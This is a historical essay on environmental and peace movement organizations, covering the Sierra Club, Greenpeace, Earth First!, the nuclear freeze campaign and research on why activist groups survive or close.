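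Even a passive member can help a group establish its right to sue. In 1972 the Supreme Court rejected a Sierra Club suit against a proposed Disney ski resort in the Sierra Nevada because the club had not shown that any of its members would be harmed. The club amended its complaint to say that its members hiked there, and the resort was never built.

### Four ways of splitting

David Brower became the Sierra Club's first executive director in 1952, when it had about 7,000 members. By 1969 it had more than 70,000. He campaigned to protect the Grand Canyon and published expensive books of photographs, some of which lost money. Several directors thought he ignored the board. They also disagreed with him about a nuclear power station at Diablo Canyon, which the board had accepted to protect a stretch of dunes elsewhere on the coast.

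In April 1969 Brower and his allies stood for election to the board. The club's members voted by post, so neither side could win by packing a meeting. Brower's slate lost badly, and he resigned in May. Within months he founded Friends of the Earth, which opposed nuclear power and lobbied openly. According to the Heritage Foundation, Friends of the Earth paired a lobbying body with a tax-exempt affiliate, which could receive deductible gifts.

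Both organizations lasted. The Sierra Club grew several times over under Michael McCloskey, who ran it until 1985. Friends of the Earth soon set up sister groups in Europe, which became an international federation. But Friends of the Earth had much the same troubles under Brower as the Sierra Club had. Most of its Washington staff left in 1972 to start a rival, and in the mid-1980s its board fought Brower over debts and layoffs until he left. Friends of the Earth merged with the rival at the end of the decade. Brower later returned to the Sierra Club's board and resigned again in 2000, complaining that it had "no real sense of urgency".

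Greenpeace nearly broke up in the late 1970s but became more centralized as a result. It began with a voyage from Vancouver in 1971 toward an American nuclear test site in Alaska. By the late 1970s a dozen or more groups used its name, and nobody had clear authority over them. The Vancouver group, which was deep in debt, sued the San Francisco group in 1979 to establish its control. David McTaggart, who led the European groups, arranged a settlement in which Vancouver dropped the suit, other offices dealt with its debts, and a new body, Greenpeace International, took charge of the name. National offices pay it a share of their income. The settlement worked because every office wanted the name and the richer ones had the money to settle, but it left ordinary supporters with almost no say.

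Dave Foreman, a former wilderness lobbyist, and four friends started Earth First! in 1980 because they thought the large environmental groups compromised too easily. It had local groups and a journal, but no officers or formal members. Some supporters damaged logging equipment or drove metal spikes into trees, which could injure sawmill workers.

By the late 1980s Foreman's circle wanted to concentrate on wilderness, while Judi Bari, an organizer in northern California, sought an alliance with timber workers. Bari renounced tree spiking in 1990. That May a bomb exploded in her car and badly injured her. The police arrested her and a fellow passenger, but prosecutors never charged them, and a jury later awarded $4.4 million for violations of their rights. The FBI had infiltrated the movement and arrested Foreman in 1989. He left in 1990 and then, with others, set up the Wildlands Project,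 which plans connected nature reserves and still exists as the Wildlands Network. The journal and local groups carried on without him.

Earth First! fits Zald and Ash's prediction that demanding organizations suffer more schisms. The Sierra Club doesn't, since it split despite asking little of most members. Its split was mainly a quarrel among leaders, and few members had to choose a side because anyone could pay dues to both the club and Brower's new organization. Both sides also had resources of their own, as in the abolitionist split of 1840, when one side had Lewis Tappan's wealth and the other had Garrison's state society. Brower's departure did limited harm because the club kept its property and staff, while he had a reputation that could attract new donors.

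### Zero Population Growth and Environmental Action

Ehrlich and two colleagues founded Zero Population Growth in 1968, the year his book came out. The group urged Americans to have no more than two children and quickly gained more than 30,000 members. Famines killed many people in the 1970s, but far fewer than the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had forecast, largely because farmers in Asia had adopted higher-yielding wheat and rice. In 1980 he bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become scarcer and so more expensive over ten years. The inflation-adjusted prices of all five fell, and Ehrlich paid Simon.

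The organization also lost members because the American birth rate fell in 1972 below the level needed to replace the population in the long run, which made its main demand seem unnecessary. Most of its members had left by the end of the decade. John Tanton, a former president, wanted the organization to campaign against immigration, and when it would not, he founded a separate one for that purpose in 1979.

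Zero Population Growth still survived, and it renamed itself Population Connection in 2002. It trained teachers and campaigned for access to contraception, neither of which depended on famine arriving by a particular year. Like the sabbath-keeping Adventists, it gave up the dates and kept its wider belief, but unlike them it turned to work that people who had never believed the forecast could support.

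The organizers of Earth Day founded Environmental Action in 1970. That autumn it named a "Dirty Dozen" of members of Congress with poor environmental records, seven of whom lost their seats. It also lobbied for the Clean Air Act and published a magazine. But it remained small, with about 20,000 members, and closed in 1996, although it had made no failed prophecy.

Environmental Action probably closed mainly because larger groups could buy more mailings and hire more lobbyists, and because it had no legal practice or endowment to fall back on. A few good grants might have saved it. Its best idea was the Dirty Dozen list, and the League of Conservation Voters still publishes one.

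### How environmentalism became partisan

In 1970 the Senate passed the Clean Air Act without a dissenting vote, and Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed it. In 1990 another Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed amendments that had passed the House by 401 to 25. By the 2000s environmental policy was among the most partisan subjects in American politics.

*Advice for Activists from the History of Environmentalism*, written by the research group AI Impacts with AI safety campaigners in mind, argues that this was not inevitable and gives most weight to alliances. Climate campaigners worked closely with Al Gore, a rising Democrat, but did not look for equivalent Republicans, though some were interested at the time. In 1993 Democrats proposed an energy tax that exempted favoured industries, and Republicans used it to rally opposition. In 1997 the Clinton administration agreed to the Kyoto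 Protocol on greenhouse gases, although the Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against a treaty of that kind.

Environmental groups also took positions on unrelated issues that their Democratic allies cared about, and with each new position fewer people could agree with all of them. The movement's attention also shifted from local pollution to climate change. Neighbours from both parties can unite over a dam or a smoggy city, but on a global problem national leaders tell their voters what to think.

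AI Impacts says that partisanship did not make environmentalism more popular. Laws became harder to pass, and presidents of one party undid the executive actions of the other. In February 2026 the EPA dropped its legal basis for regulating greenhouse gases, and a dozen environmental and health groups sued.

The evidence that different choices would have prevented this is weaker. AI Impacts acknowledges that its evidence comes from one movement, and that fossil fuel companies and conservative think tanks bear more of the blame. American politics also became more partisan on many subjects that environmentalists had nothing to do with. Still, in 1995 only one conservative think tank regularly promoted doubt about climate science, which suggests that environmentalists could still have won some conservative support. Since then, some narrower measures have passed with votes from both parties, including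 a 2016 revision of the law on toxic chemicals.

### The Sierra Club and Greenpeace in 2026

The Sierra Club received a surge in donations during Donald Trump's first term and expanded into racial justice, labour rights and other causes. By 2022 it had "exhausted its finances and splintered its coalition", according to a New York Times investigation quoted in *What the Hell Happened To The Sierra Club?* (2025), from the environmental law blog Legal Planet. The Times blamed a loss of focus, and Legal Planet agreed that the damage was self-inflicted.

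The club had trouble with its leadership as well as its choice of causes. Its executive director, Michael Brune, left in 2021 after staff complained about their workplace. His successor, Ben Jealous, a former head of the NAACP, took over in early 2023 and made repeated cuts. The staff union, the PWU, says the club had eliminated 97 union-represented jobs by April 2025. Inside Climate News' *Layoffs, Votes of No Confidence and a Leader on Leave* reported that the union's members passed a vote of no confidence in Jealous. The board dismissed him in August 2025. E&E News' *Sierra Club announces new boss* reports that someone had filed a sexual harassment complaint against him, that the club did not disclose its reasons for the dismissal, and that Jealous said he had faced discrimination.

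Any club that spent a surge of donations on permanent salaries would have faced cuts when the surge ended, whatever causes it had chosen. Trump's return did not rescue the Sierra Club as Watt had in the 1980s. McDonnell (2026) found many environmental groups short of money, with fewer small donations and less from some large donors, in *The Sierra Club has a plan to fight Trump — and fix itself*.

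The new director, Loren Blackford, told McDonnell that membership was rising again and denied that the club had lost focus. Blackford argued that the club needs good relations with many communities because its local chapters give it standing in almost any courtroom in the country. Legal standing is a good reason to keep chapters, but it doesn't require the club to take a position on Middle East politics, one of the debates it had been drawn into. The club continued its legal work through the turmoil and, by its own count, filed nearly 200 lawsuits, briefs and administrative proceedings in 2026.

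Greenpeace has fared much worse in court. Energy Transfer, the company behind the Dakota Access oil pipeline, sued the group over protests near the Standing Rock reservation in North Dakota in 2016 and 2017. In March 2025 a jury found Greenpeace at fault for inciting illegal acts and publishing false statements, and awarded about $667 million. The judge cut this to $345 million, and on 2 November 2026 he refused a new trial, according to KFGO's *Judge denies Greenpeace request for new Dakota Access Pipeline trial* (2026). Greenpeace had argued that many local jurors resented the protests or depended on the energy industry, but the judge replied that every juror had sworn to be impartial.

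Greenpeace will appeal to the state's supreme court. It regards the case as a "SLAPP", a lawsuit meant to silence critics by exhausting them. Greenpeace (2026) also accuses Energy Transfer of erasing the Indigenous leadership of the protests. The company says the verdict holds Greenpeace responsible for harm it caused.

Greenpeace International also sued Energy Transfer in the Netherlands, and that case was moving forward in June 2026 (Drugmand, 2026, *Greenpeace's Dutch Anti-SLAPP Case Against Oil Pipeline Giant Advances*). In August the North Dakota judge ordered Greenpeace International to withdraw any claim in the Dutch case that the American suit had no legal foundation, and barred it from seeking money to offset the verdict.

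The 1979 settlement left Greenpeace with separate legal bodies under one name, but Energy Transfer sued three of them together: Greenpeace USA, Greenpeace International and the Greenpeace Fund. If the judgment survives the appeal, it could bankrupt the American organizations. Greenpeace offices elsewhere have their own supporters and income, so they could probably carry on.

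## The nuclear freeze campaign, 1979 to 1993

In the late 1970s, environmental groups across the United States were fighting nuclear power stations. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, environmentalists and peace activists saw that they could work together, according to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*. Relations between the superpowers were also worsening. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan that December, and SALT II, a treaty to limit long-range missiles, never came to a vote in the Senate.

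### One demand

Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, started out as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that test ban talks had broken down in 1963 because the United States insisted on seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. *Calling to Halt*, a history of the campaign, recounts that she wondered why they had not settled on five.

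By 1979 the main peace groups wanted the United States to unilaterally stop building nuclear weapons. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Forsberg urged a meeting of activists that December to demand the same of the Soviet Union. If they did, she said, "the great majority of the American people would completely agree with you". She had been promoting a second demand, for an end to military intervention abroad, but dropped it before the speech. Her four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980. It proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and left reductions for later.

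Americans at the time feared both the bomb and the Soviet Union. In *More Than a FREEZE*, Kemper cites polls in which 85 per cent thought the Soviet Union hostile and untrustworthy, more than 80 per cent wanted the superpowers to agree to stop making nuclear weapons, and 82 per cent opposed unilateral disarmament. Someone who held all three opinions could support a freeze on both sides.

The single demand also suited activists with different aims. At the campaign's first national conference, in March 1981, some delegates thought a freeze was worthwhile in itself. Others, including Forsberg, hoped it would lead to a wider argument about militarism, and some wanted the campaign to condemn American intervention in poorer countries as well. The delegates kept the freeze as the campaign's only demand. Forsberg wanted the movement to be "very middle class", and the organizers put the national office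 in St. Louis, although East Coast peace groups had offered to house it.

Public support was conditional. One poll found 72 per cent in favour of a freeze, but the figures roughly reversed when the question described a freeze that left the Soviet Union ahead. The campaign's supporters had agreed on a slogan but not on how to respond if offered only part of what it called for.

### From town meetings to Central Park

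Forsberg's plan for 1980 to 1984 was to win over the peace groups, then churches, unions and other large organizations, and then the wider public before entering electoral politics. Without waiting for this, Randy Kehler, who had gone to prison for resisting the Vietnam draft, and other activists in western Massachusetts put a freeze on the November 1980 ballot in three state senate districts. Wittner says this dismayed the movement's leaders, presumably because an early defeat would have hurt them. The freeze won in 59 of 62 towns. Ronald Reagan, who promised a military build-up, won the presidency the same day, and Maar notes in *A Force to be Reckoned With* that the freeze passed in 30 of the 33 communities there that Reagan carried.

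Activists elsewhere copied the idea. A local vote gave volunteers a deadline and a good chance of winning, and they could campaign without knowing much about missiles. In Cornwall, Vermont, the town meeting considered the freeze between items on a new furnace for the firehouse and land for a car park. Some Vermonters thought it presumptuous for a town to advise the president on foreign policy, but 159 of the state's 180 towns voted for the freeze in March 1982.

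On 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament, between 750,000 and a million people marched in New York and rallied in Central Park. It was the largest political demonstration in American history up to then. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties, which together had about a third of the country's voters. It passed in nine of the states and all but three of the other places.

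None of these votes bound the federal government. California's measure only required the governor to write to the president. Jo and Nick Seidita, a Unitarian couple, had begun that campaign after reading about Massachusetts. Harold Willens, a millionaire businessman, then joined and paid for much of it. He had the organizers add a promise of verification and delete a call to spend the savings on social needs, which polls suggested could lose the measure almost 10 per cent of the vote. The measure passed by 52 to 48, so he may well have been right. But the campaign spent about $2 million on advertising, and one activist complained that it had not built the local networks that could "generate 100 letters at a moment's notice".

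Reagan told a press conference that November that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the freeze campaign. An FBI report declassified the following March contradicted him. A similar charge had driven many volunteers out of SANE in 1960, but this one did little visible damage. The campaign asked as much of Moscow as of Washington, and the charge was hard to believe of supporters such as the Catholic bishops and the Young Women's Christian Association.

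### A small office and 1,800 chapters

The Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign, the movement's central organization, thought of its national office as a clearinghouse. At its peak, according to Kleidman, the office had 25 paid staff and $1.3 million a year in 1984 dollars. State and local groups employed the equivalent of another 55 full-time staff. The 1,800 local chapters had between 45,000 and 72,000 active volunteers, or 25 to 40 each. The movement therefore had at least 560 volunteers for every paid worker, compared with no more than 20 in the Emergency Peace Campaign of the 1930s.

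Chapters paid no dues and did not formally affiliate, so a group of neighbours could start one in an evening, which helps to explain how the campaign spread so fast. It also meant that the national office had no claim on the chapters' money. Some chapters contributed, but others could not or would not, and the office relied on foundations and large donors, most of whom had not supported peace groups before. McCarthy and Zald expected local ties to make an organization more stable. The campaign's volunteers had those ties, but most of the national office's funders did not.

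### Congress and the 1984 election

The campaign's original strategy document warned that entering national politics too early would do more harm than good. In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, announced a freeze resolution in Congress. In *Peace Movements and Policy*, Cortright (2024) argues that the movement could not sit by while politicians spoke for its cause. Cortright directed SANE at the time, so he is also defending a choice he helped make.

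Activists had asked for an immediate freeze, but the resolution called on the president to decide "when and how" to achieve one. Over 15 months of amendments, the text grew from 16 lines to 152. The version the House passed in May 1983, by 278 votes to 149, was not binding. Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told his colleagues that, hawk or dove, you "can interpret anything you want in this resolution". Later that month the House approved $625 million for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads. The Senate rejected the freeze resolution that autumn.

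The national office began to spend less on local groups and more on lobbying. It expanded its Washington offices, partly at the expense of a plan to hire more field organizers. In 1984, an associated committee, Freeze Voter, organized thousands of volunteers for Walter Mondale, the Democratic presidential candidate, and for congressional candidates. All the main contenders for the Democratic nomination had endorsed the freeze, and the party put it in its platform, though the Democrats also supported several new missiles. Reagan won easily. By the end of the year, Kemper writes, the campaign had used up its money and its volunteers.

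Foundations and large donors then sharply cut their support for the freeze campaign, even though it had suffered a defeat and its chief opponent was still in the White House. SANE's income, by contrast, had dried up in 1963 after a victory, and the Sierra Club had gained members in the early 1980s because a hostile official was in power. The freeze campaign's donors may explain the difference. Kleidman cites several writers who argue that important sponsors were Democrats, or business people whom Reagan's policies had hurt. Such donors had less reason to keep giving once the election was over.

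In 1987 the Freeze Campaign merged with SANE, which had a well-known name and had gained many members the year before. The combined organization, SANE/Freeze, became Peace Action in 1993, according to Kleidman and Kemper, though some accounts give 1992. Thirty years after Forsberg launched the campaign, Wittner called Peace Action the largest grassroots peace and disarmament organization in the country. That distinction meant much less than it would have in 1982. When the United Nations held another session on disarmament in 1988, only 60,000 people demonstrated in New York.

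### Kleidman's comparison of three campaigns

Kleidman compared the Freeze Campaign with the Emergency Peace Campaign and with SANE up to 1963. He read the organizations' papers, interviewed people who had worked in them, and drew on his own experience as a freeze activist at local, state and national level. In all three cases, existing peace groups set up a new body to win one or two goals quickly, at a time when the public was afraid and officials disagreed about policy. Each body grew and then declined rapidly. Kleidman left out protests against wars already under way, because they draw on different people and face a more united government.

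| | Emergency Peace Campaign, 1936–37 | SANE, 1957–63 | Freeze Campaign, 1979–86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National paid staff at peak | 200 | 12 | 25 |
| Highest yearly budget (1984 dollars) | almost $2 million | $760,000 | $1.3 million |
| Local chapters | almost 1,700 | 175 | 1,800 |
| Active volunteers | 3,000–4,000 | 4,000–7,000 | 45,000–72,000 |
| Main source of national money | wealthy Quakers | small gifts | foundations and large donors |
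| Chapters when the national office closed or declined | all closed | some stayed strong | many stayed strong |

Kleidman thought it too simple to ask, as earlier writers mostly had, whether paid staff increase or reduce volunteer work. He divided volunteer work into several parts, including how many people took part, how long they stayed, how freely they ran their own affairs and how well they knew their communities. A staff decision can improve one of these and harm another. In the Freeze Campaign, Kehler, who held a paid post at a peace centre, introduced the local referendum, which brought in thousands of volunteers. The national office then employed travelling organizers to train them. Later the office shifted its attention to Washington and, according to critics Kleidman cites, let politicians take over the campaign's leadership. Many volunteers left. The chapters stayed largely independent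 even as the campaign shrank, although Michels would have expected the officials to tighten their control over them.

The three organizations differed most in what they left locally. The Emergency Peace Campaign left no chapters, but many freeze chapters survived the movement's national decline, and some gained volunteers and even paid staff.

Oregon Peaceworks, one of the strongest state groups, provided the impetus for the American Peace Test, which activists formed in 1986 to organize mass trespassing at the nuclear test site in Nevada. Police arrested more than 13,000 people there between 1985 and 1988. The Oregon organizers also persuaded Mike Kopetski, a state legislator, to run for Congress and join them at the test site. He lost narrowly in 1988 and won in 1990. In 1991 he introduced an amendment to suspend American nuclear tests.

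In 1992 Congress passed a moratorium that stopped nuclear tests for nine months and called for ending them after 1996. President George H. W. Bush opposed it but signed because its sponsors had attached it to a bill with $500 million for a physics project in his home state of Texas. The national Freeze Campaign had ceased to exist five years earlier. President Clinton extended the moratorium and negotiated a worldwide test ban treaty. The Senate refused to ratify the treaty, but its monitoring network of 321 stations is as durable an institution as anything the freeze movement helped to bring about. This account is Cortright's. Other governments and campaigners also worked for the ban.

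Three cases cannot prove that local chapters make a movement last. The tiny chapters of the Emergency Peace Campaign would probably have vanished under any structure. Many freeze chapters grew out of churches and older activist networks, which might have kept people together anyway. Kleidman doesn't count the chapters that survived, and he seems to have estimated the number of volunteers from the number of chapters. All three campaigns also declined, so comparing them cannot show what would have prevented the decline. Kleidman himself says that finding the conditions behind each pattern would take more cases.

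### Why the campaign declined

Many accounts blame co-optation, and there is good evidence that the White House tried it. Maar found a memo in which an aide, James Cicconi, argued that the administration would "not succeed in co-opting any significant part" of the movement unless it adopted the language of a freeze. Another official advised against mocking people whose beliefs might have moral roots. In March 1983 Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, or "Star Wars", a shield meant to make nuclear missiles useless. Maar thinks the campaign never recovered from the proposal, because Reagan could now present himself as the one with a plan to end the nuclear danger.

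*Calling to Halt* adds that the movement was easier to co-opt because it had no militant wing. That may be true, but militants might also have driven away supporters such as the bishops and the Vermont town meetings.

Co-optation works only if people accept the substitute. Meyer's explanation for SANE's decline fits here too, since by 1984 Reagan was talking about negotiation and compromise and seemed to have the problem under control. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* reports that support for higher military spending fell from 61 per cent in 1981 to 16 per cent in 1985. The public had moved closer to the campaign's view of the arms build-up while losing interest in the campaign. Co-optation and success therefore look like two descriptions of much the same events, and writers choose between them largely according to how much they had hoped the campaign would achieve.

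Changes in the Soviet Union came too late to have started the campaign's decline. Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, after the volunteers and the money had gone. If anything, earlier Soviet conduct had hurt the campaign, especially the shooting down of a Korean airliner in September 1983, which deepened distrust of any agreement with Moscow. Gorbachev probably explains why the movement did not recover. In 1987 he and Reagan signed the INF Treaty, which eliminated their medium-range missiles, and the Cold War ended soon afterwards. The political scientist Michael Heaney describes the antinuclear movement as mostly in abeyance since then.

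The campaign's loose structure left the national office vulnerable when the public lost interest, though it cannot explain why interest fell. Annual dues of $5 from each active volunteer would have raised between $225,000 and $360,000, enough to keep a small staff after the foundations stopped giving money, but they would also have put off some of the people who joined. The organizers chose to grow quickly, and in 1981 nobody could have known how soon public interest would fade.

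### Whether it changed policy

Wittner, a historian of the antinuclear movement, argues that the campaign achieved far more than it seemed to. Reagan had opposed every nuclear arms control agreement that earlier presidents had negotiated. In April 1982, a month after the resolution reached Congress, he began to say that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Robert McFarlane, his national security adviser, later recalled that the White House had seen the freeze as a possible threat to Reagan's re-election. Wittner also notes that Gorbachev met leaders of the Western peace movement and said that antiwar organizations had influenced his thinking.

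There is strong evidence that the campaign changed what Reagan said, since his language shifted while his staff were writing memos about how to answer the freeze. The evidence that it changed what he did is weaker. Several historians think Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons and needed no persuading, though Maar disagrees. The arms talks were largely deadlocked until Gorbachev came to power. NATO went ahead with its new missiles in Europe in 1983, and supporters of that decision can argue that the missiles gave the Soviet Union a reason to bargain. Kemper finds it unhelpful to credit the INF Treaty to either the peace movement or the diplomats, and notes that protest in Europe also put pressure on Washington.

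Wittner goes too far when he says that the campaign had achieved its goals by the early 1990s. The superpowers never negotiated a freeze, and the American navy kept putting new Trident missiles on its submarines through the 1990s.

Meyer warns that officials rarely admit to giving way to protesters, so memoirs and interviews are a poor guide. He suggests looking for changes in policy that are hard to explain without the movement. The best examples come from Congress. The original plan was for 200 MX missiles, but by 1985 a coalition that included SANE had helped limit the number to 50. The coalition's lobbyists had influence partly because local activists could flood a wavering member's office with calls and letters.

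### The physicians

Several of the professional groups that supported the freeze have lasted. Physicians for Social Responsibility began in Boston in 1961 and was almost inactive by the mid-1970s. It revived with the help of Helen Caldicott, an Australian paediatrician who left medicine to campaign. Its members used medical evidence to attack the government's civil defence plans, and it distributed *The Last Epidemic*, a film about what a nuclear explosion would do to the San Francisco area. In 1980 American and Soviet doctors founded International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985.

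Both organizations outlived the Freeze Campaign. The demand for a freeze made little sense once the superpowers were scrapping missiles, but whatever Congress or the Kremlin did, doctors could still warn that hospitals would be helpless after a nuclear attack. Doctors also had colleagues, journals and conferences that did not depend on the movement, and medical schools kept training potential members. Physicians for Social Responsibility later took up pollution and climate change as threats to health, much as the Federation of American Scientists broadened its work.

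A shared profession did not keep the group active when the public stopped worrying, and it nearly disappeared in the 1970s. The profession probably did make revival easier, since Caldicott and her colleagues could start with a name and an obvious set of people to approach. Doctors were also too few to do what the freeze chapters did, and could not have won the vote in 59 towns by themselves.

In 2007 the international physicians' group launched the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, a coalition that pressed for a treaty banning the weapons. The coalition won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017, the year 122 governments voted to adopt the treaty. No country with nuclear weapons has joined it.

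## Which organizations survive and which activists stay

Kleidman compared three peace campaigns, all of which faded. To find out why some groups last, researchers need larger samples that include groups that did. Sociologists have assembled such samples of organizations since the 1970s, but the research on individual activists is much weaker.

### Gamson's 53 protest groups

In *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), William Gamson traced the histories of 53 American groups that challenged established interests between 1800 and 1945. Nearly twenty years later, Giugni (1994), in *The outcomes of social movements*, still considered it the most systematic study of its kind. Gamson asked whether a group's opponents came to accept it as a legitimate spokesman, and whether the people it spoke for gained anything new. Twenty groups achieved both, 22 achieved neither, and six won gains without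 acceptance. The other five won acceptance without gains, which Gamson called co-optation.

In Gamson's sample, groups with a single demand succeeded more often than groups with several. Successful groups also tended to be centralized, to avoid factional splits and to be bureaucratic, meaning that they had a written constitution, a list of members and several levels of officers. The success of bureaucratic groups contrasts with Michels's expectation that officials and rules would make an organization timid, and with Piven and Cloward's view that building an organization wasted a brief opportunity.

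Gamson also found that groups that used violence did better than others, and that groups whose opponents attacked them did worse. He took violence as a sign that a group already felt strong, not as the reason it won. The studies of strikes that Giugni reviews conflict. Taft and Ross concluded that violence nearly always hurt American unions, and Snyder and Kelly found that violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 succeeded less often than peaceful ones. Shorter and Tilly found the reverse in France.

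Gamson's study has two limits that matter here. He measured success rather than survival, and a group can succeed and then close, as the main suffrage association did. He also looked at one characteristic at a time. Critics pointed out that a large share of his groups were trade unions, which usually have officers, membership lists and specific demands, so several of his findings may simply reflect the success of unions.

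### Goldstone's objection

In 1980 Jack Goldstone reanalysed Gamson's published data and concluded that a group's organization and tactics had made no difference. Groups that tried to remove their opponents from power nearly always failed, while most groups with more modest aims eventually got something. The timing of their success depended on national crises. Goldstone treated the date of success as a random event and found that it did not depend on how a group was organized.

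Even if Goldstone is right that groups win because a crisis has come, organization is still useful. Nobody can predict the crisis, so a group has to last until it arrives, as the American Missionary Association did before the Civil War.

Giugni summarizes the work of several researchers who defended Gamson. Steedly and Foley had already reanalysed the data with methods that weigh several characteristics at once. They found that success depended most on not trying to displace opponents, then on the number of allies, the absence of factions, specific and limited goals, and a willingness to use sanctions. Mirowsky and Ross found that the things a group controls, especially its beliefs and goals, mattered more than outside support or circumstances. In 1992 Frey and colleagues analysed Gamson's original data, a version with Goldstone's corrections and a version with their own. They concluded that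 groups gained more if they avoided factions and did not try to displace their opponents. They also agreed with Goldstone that circumstances belong in the explanation.

All these researchers used the same 53 groups, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The finding about factions is also hard to interpret, because failure can just as easily cause a split. Falling income, for example, helped divide the American Anti-Slavery Society. United groups do seem to win more often, but it is much less certain that preventing a split would have saved the groups that lost.

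### Formal structure in two women's organizations

Suzanne Staggenborg's *Consequences of Professionalization and Formalization in the Pro-Choice Movement* (1988) draws on the histories of 13 organizations that campaigned for legal abortion. Those with written procedures and a clear division of labour kept going when the issue was out of the news, partly because somebody had the job of raising money and keeping in touch with members. But volunteers and less formal groups, rather than paid professionals, did most of the work of starting the movement and inventing its tactics.

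The following year Staggenborg compared two feminist organizations in Chicago. The Chicago Women's Liberation Union was loosely organized and decentralized. It started many new projects but dissolved in 1977. The Chicago chapter of the National Organization for Women was more centralized, tried fewer new things and survived. Two organizations in one city are a small sample, and the Union also suffered from fights with left-wing sects that a stricter structure might not have prevented. Still, Staggenborg's comparison suggests a possible reason Gamson's bureaucratic groups did better, which could not be learned from his tables.

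### American peace groups after the freeze

In 1988, a year after the Freeze Campaign merged with SANE, researchers surveyed the peace groups that remained. From a directory of 7,700 American groups, they wrote to all 500 that reported a budget of more than $30,000 and to one in twenty of the rest. About half of each set replied.

Nine in ten groups were small and had no staff, and fewer than 3 per cent had a budget above $100,000. Two-thirds of the smaller groups were less than seven years old, so they had started during or after the surge of interest in the freeze. Only 28 per cent of the smaller groups said they had a clear structure, compared with 55 per cent of the larger ones. The smaller groups also listed more major goals than the larger ones, despite having far less money and time. Most wanted to change American foreign policy, but few put much effort into changing Congress.

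Edwards and Foley (2003), in *Social Movement Organizations Beyond The Beltway*, divided the peace groups of the late 1980s into four kinds. The most numerous were small groups without a tax exemption. The others were small local groups with an exemption, larger local groups with one, and national organizations. Most earlier research had covered only the national organizations. Most movement histories also cover only national organizations, so it is risky to apply their lessons to a small local group.

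Researchers surveyed the peace groups again in 1992. By then the Cold War had ended, and much of the fear that had brought people into the movement had gone. *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement* (Edwards and Marullo, 1995) examined which groups had closed. *Resource Mobilization and Organizational Mortality in the North Carolina Environmental Movement, 2003-2009* (Kim, 2012) reports several of its results. Groups were less likely to close if they had at least a minimal formal structure or if they lobbied state or local legislators, and more likely to close if they worked in party election campaigns. The Freeze Campaign's exhaustion after the 1984 election fits this last result.

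Edwards and Marullo found that small local groups with some paid staff closed more often than those run only by volunteers, although they had expected paid staff to help groups survive. A likely reason is that a group with one employee has to raise money for a salary every month or lay that person off, while a volunteer group can meet less often for a year or two and start again when members have more time.

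These results come from one movement during an unusually steep decline, so they may not apply in better times. Visiting the state legislature may also have had nothing to do with a group's survival, because a group with capable, energetic members is more likely both to make such visits and to survive.

### Environmental groups in North Carolina

Kim's own study covers a more ordinary period. In 2002 two sociologists compiled a list of 738 environmental organizations in North Carolina, from neighbourhood groups to state offices of national bodies. They drew a random sample of 400 and interviewed somebody from 187 of them. *The Organizational Structure of Local Environmentalism* (Andrews and Edwards, 2011) describes the survey. Kim had complete enough data for 177 groups and found in January 2010 that 35 of them, about 20 per cent, were no longer active.

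Of the 76 groups run only by volunteers, 28 per cent had closed, compared with 14 per cent of the 101 groups with paid staff. But the two kinds of group differed in many other ways. The typical volunteer group had a budget of $5,000 a year, while the typical staffed group had $260,000. Once Kim accounted for size, age, tactics and other characteristics, staffed and volunteer groups were about equally likely to close.

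Membership mattered more than money to a group's survival. Kim found that each doubling of membership was associated with about a quarter lower odds of closing (the chance that a group closed divided by the chance that it survived). Budget size made no clear difference once Kim accounted for membership and tactics, though a larger budget may have helped groups that had salaries to pay.

Groups that dealt regularly with local and state government, such as by meeting officials, serving on advisory boards and helping to draft local rules, were less likely to close. This held for both volunteer and staffed groups, and it matches what Edwards and Marullo found among peace groups. Kim reports that, in Walker and McCarthy's study, organizations of poor people survived better if they held public meetings at which they asked officials to account for their actions. Because it appears in three samples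 from different movements, this is one of the better-supported findings about survival. However, more energetic groups may be more likely both to work with officials and to survive, which could explain all three results.

Groups that took part in lawsuits were more likely to close. The survey asked whether a group had been a party to an environmental lawsuit or had helped others with one, and groups that had done either had almost four times the odds of closing. The Environmental Defense Fund and the NRDC built lasting organizations on lawsuits, but they had staff lawyers and the Ford Foundation's money. In North Carolina, the higher risk was clear only among volunteer groups, for whom one long case could take all their money and energy. Some may also have formed to fight a single landfill or road and disbanded when the case ended.

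Older groups at first seemed more likely to survive, but Kim found that this advantage disappeared after accounting for their other characteristics, except among volunteer groups. Among researchers who study many kinds of organization, some find that new groups are the most fragile, while others find a "honeymoon" in which the founders' enthusiasm and first donations protect a group for a while before the risk rises. An urgent movement should have an especially strong honeymoon, since alarm brings in both enthusiasm and donations. Kitts (2009), in *Paradise Lost?*, studied American communes from 1609 to 1965 and found evidence that they both matured and decayed with age. Communes require more of their members than almost any other organization, so they may be a better guide to intense movements than the Sierra Club's local chapters.

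Kim's separate results for staffed and volunteer groups are uncertain because only about 21 volunteer groups and 14 staffed groups had closed. Kim tried to estimate the effects of about a dozen characteristics in each set, so a few unusual groups can change the results. The findings for all 177 groups together are more reliable, but they cover only one state over seven years and use information about each group from the start of the period.

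### Staff, members and national offices

Other studies support Kim's conclusion that having paid staff does not determine whether an organization survives. Minkoff found no relation between staff and survival among national organizations of women and of racial and ethnic minorities, and Walker and McCarthy found none among organizations of poor people. These results, like Kleidman's mixed findings, suggest that what employees do matters more than whether a group has any.

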